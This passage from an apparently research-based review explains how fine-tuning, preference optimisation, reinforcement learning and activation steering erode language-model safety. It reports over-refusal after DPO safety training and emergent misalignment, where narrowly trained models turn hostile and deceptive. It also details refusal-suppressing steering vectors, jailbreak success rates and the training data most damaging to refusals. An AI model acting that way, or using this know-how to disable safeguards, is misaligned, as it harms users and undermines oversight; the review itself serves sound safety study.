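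Fine-tuning can also damage kinds of safety that have little to do with refusal. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure. One test added a contradictory narrative to 28 cases that the fine-tuned model had judged correctly, and the model reversed its judgement in 14 of them. Testing the model with harmful requests would not reveal this problem, which could matter more in a clinic than a willingness to write malware.

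*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports similar results on other tests. Training on programming examples improved a model's Python but increased its bias on a test of stereotypes, and training on medical questions improved medical accuracy but lowered scores for truthfulness. In one of the paper's four settings, though, fine-tuning improved the behaviour the researchers were monitoring.

These findings make the conflicting results of the 100-model audit less surprising. Declining a request, avoiding stereotypes and noticing a contradiction in a patient's story probably depend on different abilities, so the same training could strengthen one and weaken another. A medical model might get better at spotting a dangerous dose while becoming more likely to explain how to poison someone. Averaging the two results into one safety score would hide both changes.

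### The same data in nine languages

The language of the training data also matters. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 harmless English instructions with answers, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to fine-tune two small models from each of three families (Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3) on each language separately, and trained every version three times with different seeds.

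The test consisted of 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the training data. Native speakers checked the translated requests and rewrote the inaccurate ones. The table shows the share of requests that the smallest model in each family complied with, before and after fine-tuning on three of the languages.

| Model | Training language | Tested in English | Tested in training language |
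|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | as left |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | as left |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | as left |
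| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Gemma became much more compliant whatever the language. Llama trained on Hindi became more compliant in English but less so in Hindi. Qwen appears to have become safer, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so it may simply have become worse at following instructions. It had also complied with 83 per cent of the harmful English requests before any fine-tuning, so it had little safety to lose.

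The larger models, which had three or four billion weights, generally changed less, though there were some exceptions outside English. Training Gemma-3-4B in English hardly changed its behaviour in that language, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as the original model had. A smaller experiment used gentler training settings on models with 8 to 14 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with more harmful requests in English, while two Qwen models complied with fewer.

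Across all six small models, training and testing in another language usually produced a larger proportional rise in compliance than training and testing in English. This is partly because the original models tended to comply less in other languages, so the same rise in percentage points is proportionally larger.

Hawkins and colleagues found no simple explanation. Changes in general ability did not consistently match changes in safety. Compliance was higher in languages with more text online, but the correlation was statistically significant only for the smallest Gemma and Llama models, and only when they were tested in the training language. Poor translation may explain some of the Irish results, since reviewers judged 17 per cent of a sample of the Irish training data inaccurate, compared with no more than 2 per cent for any other language.

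The non-English scores are less certain than the English ones because the researchers translated the answers back into English before classifying them automatically. Reviewers found that more than 90 per cent of these translations were accurate in most languages, but only 74 per cent in Irish and Tagalog. Translation errors could hardly explain Gemma's large change in Portuguese, where 94 per cent of the translations were accurate.

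### Which harmless data does the most damage

Filtering out harmful content is not enough to make a data set safe for fine-tuning, because the data sets in these experiments contained little or none. Researchers have found some properties of data sets that are associated with greater damage, but none that reliably predicts it before training.

Earlier work on text and images found that harmless examples tend to do more damage when their activations inside the model are closer to those of harmful content, according to a summary of *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. This makes sense if the model handles the two kinds of request in similar ways, since training it to answer the harmless ones would then carry over more easily to the harmful ones. Two examples that both look innocent to a reader can produce quite different activations, so the risk depends on the model as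 well as the data.

How closely the new data resembles the original safety-training data may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this similarity among the factors that can override safety training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the original safety data. But in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025), the data set most similar to a published collection of safety examples was the least damaging.

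That data set was ORCA, which contains instructions with detailed explanations. Kim and colleagues trained a Llama model on 15,000 ORCA examples and found an attack success rate of zero on direct harmful requests. Training on a similar number of Dolly examples gave a rate of 16.0 per cent. With about 50,000 examples, the rates were 0.2 per cent for ORCA and 18.5 per cent for Alpaca. The amount of data therefore cannot explain the difference. Neither can a failure to learn from ORCA, since the models trained on it scored higher for following instructions. Kim and colleagues also doubt that ORCA's similarity to the safety examples explains it, because that similarity was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.002 for Dolly and 0.005 for Alpaca.

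Personal information may also make training data more damaging to safety. The booking-support study compared models trained on the same kind of messages with and without personal details, and safety fell furthest when the details were left in. Developers already have good reason to remove them, since a fine-tuned model may repeat them to other users.

Fine-tuning a model on safe responses to one set of harmful prompts can make it less safe on another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected a stronger model's safe responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in several languages and used LoRA to train three open models to imitate them. On a separate multilingual test, the jailbreak success rate rose for all three models, by up to 16.6 percentage points.

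### How much poor training settings explain

Kim and colleagues argue that careless training causes most of the damage. Three settings matter most in their experiments. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. The batch size is the number of examples averaged before each step. Gradient accumulation combines several batches into one step, which has much the same effect as a larger batch. High learning rates and small batches produce large, erratic steps, which may destroy refusals that the developer could have kept.

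Their main experiment supports this. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Dolly with ordinary settings had an attack success rate of 16.0 per cent on direct requests. With the best settings they found, the rate was 4.6 per cent, and the model's instruction-following score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca the attack rate fell from 18.5 to 8.1 per cent, though the instruction-following score also fell slightly. These attack rates come from a crude method that counts an answer as safe if it contains a typical refusal phrase.

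Better settings helped much less against jailbreaks. The next table compares ordinary settings with the best ones for three models fine-tuned on Dolly. Lower scores are better for the two kinds of attack, and higher scores for harmless prompts.

| Model | Direct requests | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16.0 → 4.6 | 57.5 → 48.9 | 80.5 → 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 → 13.3 | 83.1 → 66.7 | 88.6 → 80.0 |
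| Phi-3-3B | 49.0 → 18.3 | 80.0 → 65.7 | 82.9 → 77.6 |

The best settings cut successful direct requests by 63 to 79 per cent but successful jailbreaks by only 15 to 20 per cent. The comparison leaves out the unmodified models, some of which may have been easy to jailbreak already, so it does not show how much of the remaining weakness came from fine-tuning. The models also did worse on harmless prompts with the better settings, so some of the gain in safety may have come from the models answering less often in general.

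Other studies agree that settings matter but find damage even with cautious ones. Qi and colleagues also saw more harm with higher learning rates and smaller batches, but the Llama results in their main table came from the recommended settings. Hawkins and colleagues repeated some of their training with the LoRA correction scaled to a quarter of its usual strength. Gemma-3-1B's compliance in English then rose from 30.2 per cent to between 36.8 and 44.8 per cent, a much smaller rise than at full strength. But when they trained and tested the model in Hindi, the gentler setting made no real difference: compliance was 43.3 per cent, compared with 42.0 at full strength.

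Gentler settings can also make a model less accurate. In *DataRx* (2026), models trained at a higher learning rate were generally more accurate at their tasks, so a developer who chooses settings only for accuracy, as many do, could easily end up with those that weaken safety more. A Mistral model lost a substantial amount of safety even at a conservative learning rate. *DataRx* suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk by combining low learning rates with models that were unusually safe before fine-tuning.

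Nikkumbh and colleagues separated the effect of the change's size from that of its direction. They took the finished Tiny Aya model described earlier and kept only a quarter of the change that training had made to its weights. The share of Korean answers flagged as unsafe still rose by 4.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 6.6), with no detectable loss in the model's ability to follow instructions. They then made random changes to the original weights that were as large as the full change from training, and detected no rise in unsafe answers. In this model, then, the harm came from the direction in which training moved the weights, and smaller steps in that direction would reduce the harm without necessarily removing it.

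*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also offers theoretical support for this view. It analyses two kinds of fine-tuning that try to preserve safety, and derives limits on how well a model can stay safe while gaining a new ability. These limits depend partly on how similar the data sets are and how much their contexts overlap. If the theory applies to real products, good settings can bring a developer closer to the limits but not past them.

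The objection therefore seems about half right. Poor settings explain much of the damage seen in tests with direct requests, and a developer who tries several settings should compare the resulting models on safety as well as accuracy. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that good settings make fine-tuning on harmless data safe, particularly for models that will face jailbreaks or serve users in several languages.

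### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers can cause a different failure. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models trained only to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. According to Gulati and Raval's *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), these models expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious life advice and acted deceptively. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the bad behaviour extends far beyond the training examples.

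A model with weakened refusals helps with harmful requests, but still gives a decent recipe to someone who asks for one. A model with emergent misalignment may answer an innocent question with advice that could harm the user, who has no idea that anything is wrong.

The two failures also call for different tests. Attack success rate could miss a model that still refuses harmful requests but gives bad advice about money or marriage. Testers need to ask ordinary, open-ended questions from outside the product's field and check whether the answers are hostile, deceptive or dangerous. The harmless requests in the minimum test set would help a little, but they are designed to look harmful, unlike most of what users ask.

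Gulati and Raval studied the failure in Gemma3-4B, a model that accepts both images and text. They built about 1,800 training examples, each pairing a question about a photograph of a face with a racially stereotyped answer, and trained the model on 1,500 of them with LoRA. They then asked it 250 questions about everyday images and 150 questions without images, none of them related to the training data. Another model rated the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100.

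Training raised the average score on the image questions from 1.4 to 70.7, while the score on the questions without images reached 41.2. The gap was wider when the researchers used much smaller LoRA matrices. That model scored 39.1 with images but only 1.2 without, so a developer who tested it with text alone would have found no problem.

Gulati and Raval sampled three answers to each question and kept the worst, so these scores show how bad the model can be more than how bad it usually is. The averages of the three answers followed the same trends. The paper also reports that mixing 10 per cent of harmful examples into otherwise harmless data raised the score to 39.12, but it gives exactly the same score for the small LoRA matrices trained on entirely harmful data, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

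Gulati and Raval made their data harmful on purpose, but a developer could collect similar data by accident. Old customer-service records may contain prejudiced replies, and code from a company's archive may have unnoticed security holes. A filter for offensive words would catch some of the replies but none of the code. Checking such data requires someone who knows the field well enough to recognise a wrong answer.

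## Preference optimisation

DPO, the best-known version of preference optimisation, can weaken a model's refusals even when the developer is using it to teach the model to refuse. Being able to mark harmful answers as the worse ones therefore does not necessarily make preference optimisation safer than SFT.

### The DPO loss

DPO training reduces the following loss for each pair of answers:

loss = −ln σ(β × (gap − reference gap))

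gap = ln p(preferred answer) − ln p(rejected answer)

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer. The reference gap is the same calculation for the reference model, which is normally a copy of the model saved before training. The function σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β, often 0.1, determines how soon the loss levels off as the gap widens, so a higher value tends to keep the model closer to the reference.

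When training starts, the two gaps are equal and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, but it does not depend on the preferred answer's absolute probability.

Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a probability of 10 per cent and the rejected one 5 per cent. After training, the figures are 4 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The preferred answer used to be twice as likely as the rejected one and is now 40 times as likely, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55 (with β at 0.1). By this measure the training has worked, but the model is now less than half as likely to give the preferred answer. The 10.9 percentage points that the two answers lost must have gone to other answers, which the developer never marked as good or bad.

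### Likelihood displacement

Several research groups reported in 2024 that DPO tends to make both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred answers while training reduces the loss.

How much this matters depends on which responses gain the lost probability. If a model becomes less likely to write "I can't help with that" and more likely to write "I'm unable to help with that", nothing important has changed, and Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign. They call it catastrophic if much worse answers become more likely, such as instructions for the crime the user asked about.

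A small example shows how training can favour an answer that appears in neither half of the pair. A model chooses its next token by comparing its hidden state (the residual stream after the last layer) with an output vector for each token. It multiplies the two vectors together, number by number, and adds up the results to get the token's score. Tokens with higher scores are more likely. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the model knows three words:

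- No = (2, 1)
- Never = (2, 0)
- Yes = (−1, 3)

A developer trains the model to prefer No to Never. Moving the hidden state in the direction of the vector for No minus the vector for Never, which is (0, 1), widens the gap between their scores fastest. Each unit of movement adds 1 to the score for No, 3 to the score for Yes and nothing to the score for Never. The table starts from a hidden state of (1, 0).

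| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 25.9% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 0.60 |

The probability of "No" rises at first, but "Yes" soon overtakes it, and the loss falls throughout. "No" and "Never" have almost the same meaning, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes most of what they share. The remaining direction has little to do with refusing, and here it happens to point towards "Yes".

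The example is much simpler than a real model, which has thousands of numbers in its hidden state and tens of thousands of tokens or more in its vocabulary. A real model also can't move its hidden state freely, because it computes the state from weights that it uses for every other prompt. Most importantly, training changes the output vectors too, which raises No's score directly. In the example, this would double the initial rise in No's score from 1 to 2, still less than the rise of 3 for Yes. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state stays fixed and only the output vectors change, training on a single pair of one-token answers never makes the preferred answer less likely. The effect therefore requires the hidden state to move, at least in this simple case. A later section considers how closely DPO as a whole resembles a shift in activations.

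### One-word answers in real models

Razin and colleagues also observed the effect in real models. They gave OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B a short round of SFT, then used DPO to train each on a single prompt that asked whether the model would make a particular statement and had one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 85 to 1 per cent at its largest drop, averaged across runs.

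Much of that probability initially went to Yes, which gained 40 percentage points on average in the first five steps. By step 100, however, the biggest gains had gone to other forms of "no", such as the lower-case word. The reversal was therefore temporary, though a developer might well stop training during such a phase.

Their theory explains the reversal much as the example does. For one-word answers, the preferred word tends to lose more probability when its output vector is similar to the rejected word's. The words that gain most have vectors that point in the direction of the difference between the two. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for No and Never had a length of 0.16 along No's vector and 3.14 at right angles to it, so training pushed the hidden state almost entirely in directions unrelated to No.

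### Scoring the similarity of two answers

With longer answers, displacement also depends on the hidden states that the model passes through while writing them. Razin and colleagues use these to calculate a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score for each pair:

CHES = (P · R) − (P · P)

P is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and R is the same sum for the rejected answer. The dot is the multiplication used above to score tokens. A higher score means that the model's hidden states for the two answers are more similar, and the theory predicts more displacement.

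If P is (3, 1) and R is (4, 1), for example, the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If R is (1, 3), it is 6 − 10 = −4. The score tends to rise with the length of the rejected answer, because a longer answer adds more hidden states to R. Doubling R from (4, 1) to (8, 2) would raise the score from 3 to 16. Razin and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses averages instead of sums, so that filtering by the score doesn't simply select for length.

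To test the score, they picked groups of 512 pairs with low, middling and high scores from two standard preference data sets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and trained models on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it would. A developer therefore can't spot the risky pairs just by looking for similar wording.

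### Training a model to refuse

The most important experiment in the paper tests what happens when a developer trains a model to refuse more often. Razin and colleagues began with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers to each of 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and an automatic judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If exactly one of the two answers was a refusal, they marked it as better. Otherwise, a separate reward model picked the better answer. They trained the models on 85 per cent of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

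After one pass through this data, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The drops on the test prompts were similar. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, and no part of it rewarded helpfulness. The researchers were following a standard recipe for making a model safer, not simulating an attacker or a careless developer.

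The preference pairs caused the fall in refusals. Because the models already refused most of the prompts, both answers were refusals in more than 70 per cent of pairs. Training then made one refusal less likely while favouring a similar one, as with No and Never. Pairs of two refusals tended to have high CHES scores, as did pairs of two compliant answers. When the researchers trained on either kind alone, refusal rates fell as they had with the full data.

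They tried three remedies. The first kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 pairs. The second added an imitation term to the loss, so that training also directly raised the probability of the preferred answer. The third used new pairs, each with a refusal and a harmful answer that people had labelled. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | Refusal rate | Average change in log probability of preferred answers |
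|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | fell from 74.4% to 33.4% | −48.1 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | rose | −27.7 |
| DPO with imitation term | did not fall | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | did not fall | +24.9 |

Filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more than the imitation term did. It worked when the researchers kept up to 15 per cent of the original pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Training on so few pairs would by itself limit the damage, but it wouldn't explain why refusal rates rose.

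The probability of the preferred answers still fell a lot after filtering, even though the model refused more often. Most of the lost probability presumably went to other refusals. A developer who monitors only the probability of the preferred answers during training could therefore raise a false alarm, and needs to count refusals as well.

The size of the drop may partly reflect the training settings. For the original pairs, the researchers used the highest of five learning rates at which training remained stable. A lower rate might have done less harm, as it often does in SFT. They used a rate five times lower for the human-labelled pairs, so the difference between the two results may not be due entirely to the data.

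The clearest lesson for developers is to pair each refusal with an answer that complies with the request. A model that already refuses nearly everything will rarely produce such pairs itself, so the developer may have to take the harmful answers from another source.

### Later explanations and fixes

Razin and colleagues note that developers have often used DPO successfully, and they don't say that it usually makes models less safe. Later researchers have mostly accepted that displacement happens but disagreed about what causes it and how best to prevent it.

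*Unintentional Unalignment* shows that displacement can happen with a single pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that interference between pairs may be responsible instead. In its experiment, one training step on one pair made the preferred answer more likely, as DPO should. With many pairs, each update also affected related answers to other prompts. These findings don't necessarily conflict. In the one-token example, the preferred answer, No, also becomes more likely at first and becomes less likely only as training continues. *Unintentional Unalignment* also shows that extra pairs can make displacement worse.

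Filtering by CHES score has drawbacks. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) tested it on UltraFeedback, where the aim was better answers in general. Keeping 90 per cent of the pairs gave better results than keeping 50 per cent. The paper's own method, MixDPO, outperformed both, as well as DPO with an added imitation term. Calculating the CHES scores took 50 minutes. Discarding similar pairs may waste useful data when safety isn't the aim, but this comparison doesn't show which method best preserves refusals.

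Other researchers have changed the training procedure. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) treats training as two optimisation problems, one nested inside the other. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the measure of distance from the reference model that underlies the DPO loss. For safety training, Zhao, Wang and colleagues argue in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that models learn unequally from the two answers in a pair. Their method adjusts the strength of training on each answer separately, and they report that it improves safety while keeping general abilities competitive.

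New fixes keep appearing, which suggests that none has become standard. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical problem for methods such as DPO. According to *Suan* (2026), safety training with DPO also frequently causes over-refusal and makes answers worse in general. A developer who uses DPO for safety should therefore check for both too few refusals and too many.

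### Pairs chosen only for helpfulness

Most developers who customise a model with preference pairs want to improve its tone or get more useful detail, not teach it to refuse. In OpenAI's example about the weather in San Francisco, both answers are harmless and quite similar, so training might well displace probability to other harmless answers about the weather. Razin and colleagues think such displacement is often benign in general training of this kind.

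DPO uses the reference model only to compare the two answers in each training pair, so if none of the prompts is harmful, the DPO loss is no more sensitive to lost refusals than the SFT loss is.

Some evidence suggests that standard preference data changes a model's attitudes less than the SFT before it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on contested subjects such as immigration and recorded whether the answers supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. SFT changed the balance quickly. Further training on UltraFeedback changed it less, which the researchers attribute to the preferred and rejected answers expressing nearly the same values. However, SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 percentage points. The study measured opinions, not refusals, and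 a model could keep its opinions while losing some of its safety margin.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared more than 5,000 choices that clinicians made between pairs of answers with the same clinicians' ratings of those answers. In 46 per cent of cases, the clinician rated the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one, and in 39 per cent no higher for accuracy. The chosen answer was rarely rated lower (4.0 per cent of cases for harmlessness and 2.1 per cent for accuracy). A medical developer who trains on such choices is therefore unlikely to reward dangerous answers often, but many of the pairs will teach the model nothing about safety.

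The most direct evidence on refusals is less reassuring. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that harmless preference pairs can weaken refusal more than harmless SFT does. Developers should therefore run the full set of safety tests after preference optimisation, even if the pairs look harmless.

### ORPO and the imitation term

ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, does without a reference model and adds imitation of the preferred answer:

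loss = −ln p(preferred) − λ × ln σ(ln odds(preferred) − ln odds(rejected))

Here p is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so long answers don't score worse simply for being long. The odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The term on the left is the SFT loss averaged over the preferred answer's tokens, and it rises whenever that answer becomes less likely.

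Suppose training reduces the average token probability of the preferred answer from 50 to 25 per cent and that of the rejected answer from 40 to 10 per cent. The odds of the preferred answer rise from 1.5 to 3 times those of the rejected one, so the comparison term of the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.29. But the imitation term rises from 0.69 to 1.39. With λ at 0.1, the total loss rises from 0.74 to 1.42, so ORPO would discourage this kind of change, which DPO can encourage.

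Razin and colleagues show mathematically that adding an imitation term to a loss like DPO's pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. They leave open whether ORPO itself suffers from displacement. In their refusal experiment, the imitation term prevented the drop in refusals, which gives some reason to think ORPO may avoid the problem.

However, the preferred answers in that experiment were often refusals. When the preferred answers are helpful replies to harmless questions, the imitation term trains the model as SFT on harmless data does, and may bring the same risks. ORPO's protection against displacement therefore does not protect safety training in general. The section on choosing between the routes covers a direct comparison of six training objectives.

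### Customisation by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common method called GRPO generates several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Many versions also penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model, using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

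The most favourable evidence for safety comes from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after reinforcement learning on such tasks, but rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

These averages exaggerate the difference because the two groups of models weren't alike. The SFT group contained two 32-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on their own data. Most of the six reinforcement-learning models were smaller, and two started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already gave harmful answers to 63 per cent of the requests in the largest test set. Only those two gave fewer harmful answers on that set after reinforcement learning.

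A fairer comparison uses the three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of answers that a classifier labelled harmful.

| Test set (number of requests) | Original | Reinforcement learning | SFT (OpenThinker) | SFT (s1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (1,000) | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 50.3 |
| Hate speech (178) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 20.2 |
| Controversial topics (40) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
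| Physical safety (100) | 16.0 | 14.0 | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| Harmful questions (100) | 10.0 | 12.0 | 33.0 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning did much less damage than SFT overall, but it wasn't harmless. The rise of 5.8 points on BeaverTails is too large to be due to chance in which requests were chosen, since the standard errors are about 1 point. The other sets are too small to detect modest changes. Differences in training data could explain part of the advantage over SFT.

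Cho and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why such training might preserve safety. In their model, the training makes each line of reasoning more likely according to how often it succeeds. If the successful lines are no more or less safe than the others, average safety stays the same. That condition seems plausible when the reward is for correct arithmetic, but less so when it is for helpfulness, because a full answer to a harmful request can look very helpful.

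Training on the model's own answers may also affect how much it forgets. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting of other abilities than SFT did, and removing the KL penalty usually made little difference. SFT on answers written by the original model still caused substantial forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the training data reduced it. Their measure of forgetting averages two safety tests with tests of other abilities, so it gives only indirect evidence about refusals.

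*RL's Razor* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing methods with and without negative examples. At the same task performance, methods that trained on the model's current answers moved it less far from the original, measured by KL divergence, than SFT and SimPO did. Negative examples were not the deciding factor. This may help explain why DPO failed in the refusal experiment even though the model had written both answers in each pair. It wrote them before training, and the pairs were not updated as the model changed.

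Distance from the original model also matters for safety. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) gave several models safety training and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. The further a model moved from its starting point, the lower its safety score, though the drop was smaller for larger models.

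A form of displacement can also occur in reinforcement learning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that GRPO sometimes barely raises the probability of correct answers, or even lowers it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools and finds that the problem worsens when wrong answers resemble right ones. Both papers study correct answers, not refusals, but a developer who uses GRPO to teach refusal could face the same difficulty as with DPO if the model's good and bad answers are nearly alike.

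## Activation steering

Studies published since 2025 have found that activation steering often weakens a model's refusals, although it leaves the weights unchanged. This sometimes happens even when the vector is only meant to change the format of the answers. The effect varies widely from one vector to the next, and some vectors make a model safer.

### The steering formula

At each layer the developer chooses to steer, the software changes the residual stream as follows:

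steered h = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation vector for a token, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The remaining layers process the altered activations.

A common way to make and use a steering vector has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of prompts that differ only in the behaviour of interest, such as "List 3 fruits" and "List 3 fruits in JSON format".
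2. Run the model on every prompt and record the activations at a chosen layer. Subtract one prompt's activations from the other's in each pair, then average the differences to get v.
3. Try several layers and strengths, and keep the combination that best produces the behaviour without spoiling the model's writing.
4. Add the vector to the activations for every request that the product receives.

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each pair, such as the fruit, and keeps what the pairs share. None of the four steps requires a harmful request, so a developer can complete them without learning how the vector affects refusals.

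Suppose the activations have only two numbers. They average (1, 2) for prompts without the JSON instruction and (4, 6) for prompts with it, so v is (3, 4). If a new prompt has activations of (2, 1), steering at a strength of 0.5 changes them to (3.5, 3).

Some methods recalculate the strength for each token. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) developed the technique of subtracting activations without an instruction from activations with it. Their method for formats measures how far the current activations lie in the direction of v, then adds enough to bring them up to the average for prompts that contain the instruction. In the example, the average JSON prompt reaches 7.2 and the new prompt reaches 2.0, so the software adds 5.2. A prompt that already asks for JSON might reach 7.0 and need only 0.2.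 The method therefore adds the most to requests that don't mention JSON, which include most harmful requests.

### Other sources of vectors

A steering vector can also be made by contrasting answers instead of prompts. To make a vector for compliance, Xiong and colleagues paired each of 100 harmless instructions with the beginning of a refusal and with the beginning of a helpful answer. They then separated the two kinds of answer using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most.

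Another method, contrastive activation addition, uses multiple-choice questions. The developer gives the model each question twice, followed once by the letter of an answer that shows a trait, such as flattery, and once by the letter of an answer that doesn't. The vector is the difference in activations at that letter, averaged over all the questions. Since the rest of the text is identical, the difference should mostly reflect the trait.

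A developer can avoid collecting pairs by using a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network trained on a model's activations at one layer. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called features, almost all of which are zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original vector from the nonzero ones. Because so few features can be nonzero at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as Python programming. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, so a developer can look for a suitable concept in a labelled list and use its direction as the steering vector.

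### A compliance vector and a JSON vector

Xiong and colleagues tested the compliance vector and a JSON vector, made with the method of Stolfo and colleagues, on three open models. They gave each model the same 400 harmful requests with and without steering, first directly and then reworded by CoP, an automated attacker that combines several persuasive techniques. A classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

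| Model | Direct, no steering | Direct, compliance | Direct, JSON | Attack, no steering | Attack, compliance | Attack, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 94.25 | 88.75 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.0 | 38.5 | 20.0 | 71.0 | 81.25 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 3.25 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 71.0 | 93.5 | 90.25 |

Both vectors weakened all three models on both tests. The attacker already succeeded most of the time before steering, which left less room for increases, so the rises under attack look smaller than some of those on direct requests. The attacker failed on 92 of the 400 requests with the original Llama 2 and on only 23 after compliance steering.

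The benefits were often small by comparison. The compliance vector reduced Llama 3's refusals of harmless prompts from 2 in 100 to none, but raised the number of direct harmful requests it answered from 8 to 154 out of 400. A developer who tested only harmless prompts would have seen a slight improvement. Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts fell further, from 18 to 1 in 100. The JSON vector raised the share of answers in valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points, to between 69 and 81 per cent, so a program reading the answers would still often fail.

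The compliance vector is meant to suppress refusals, so it is not very surprising that it weakened them. The experiment shows that this effect is not well confined to harmless requests. The researchers may also have steered harder than a careful developer would. According to the paper's description, which is not entirely consistent, they chose the strength by looking for good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate on harmful ones, whereas a developer would want that refusal rate to stay high.

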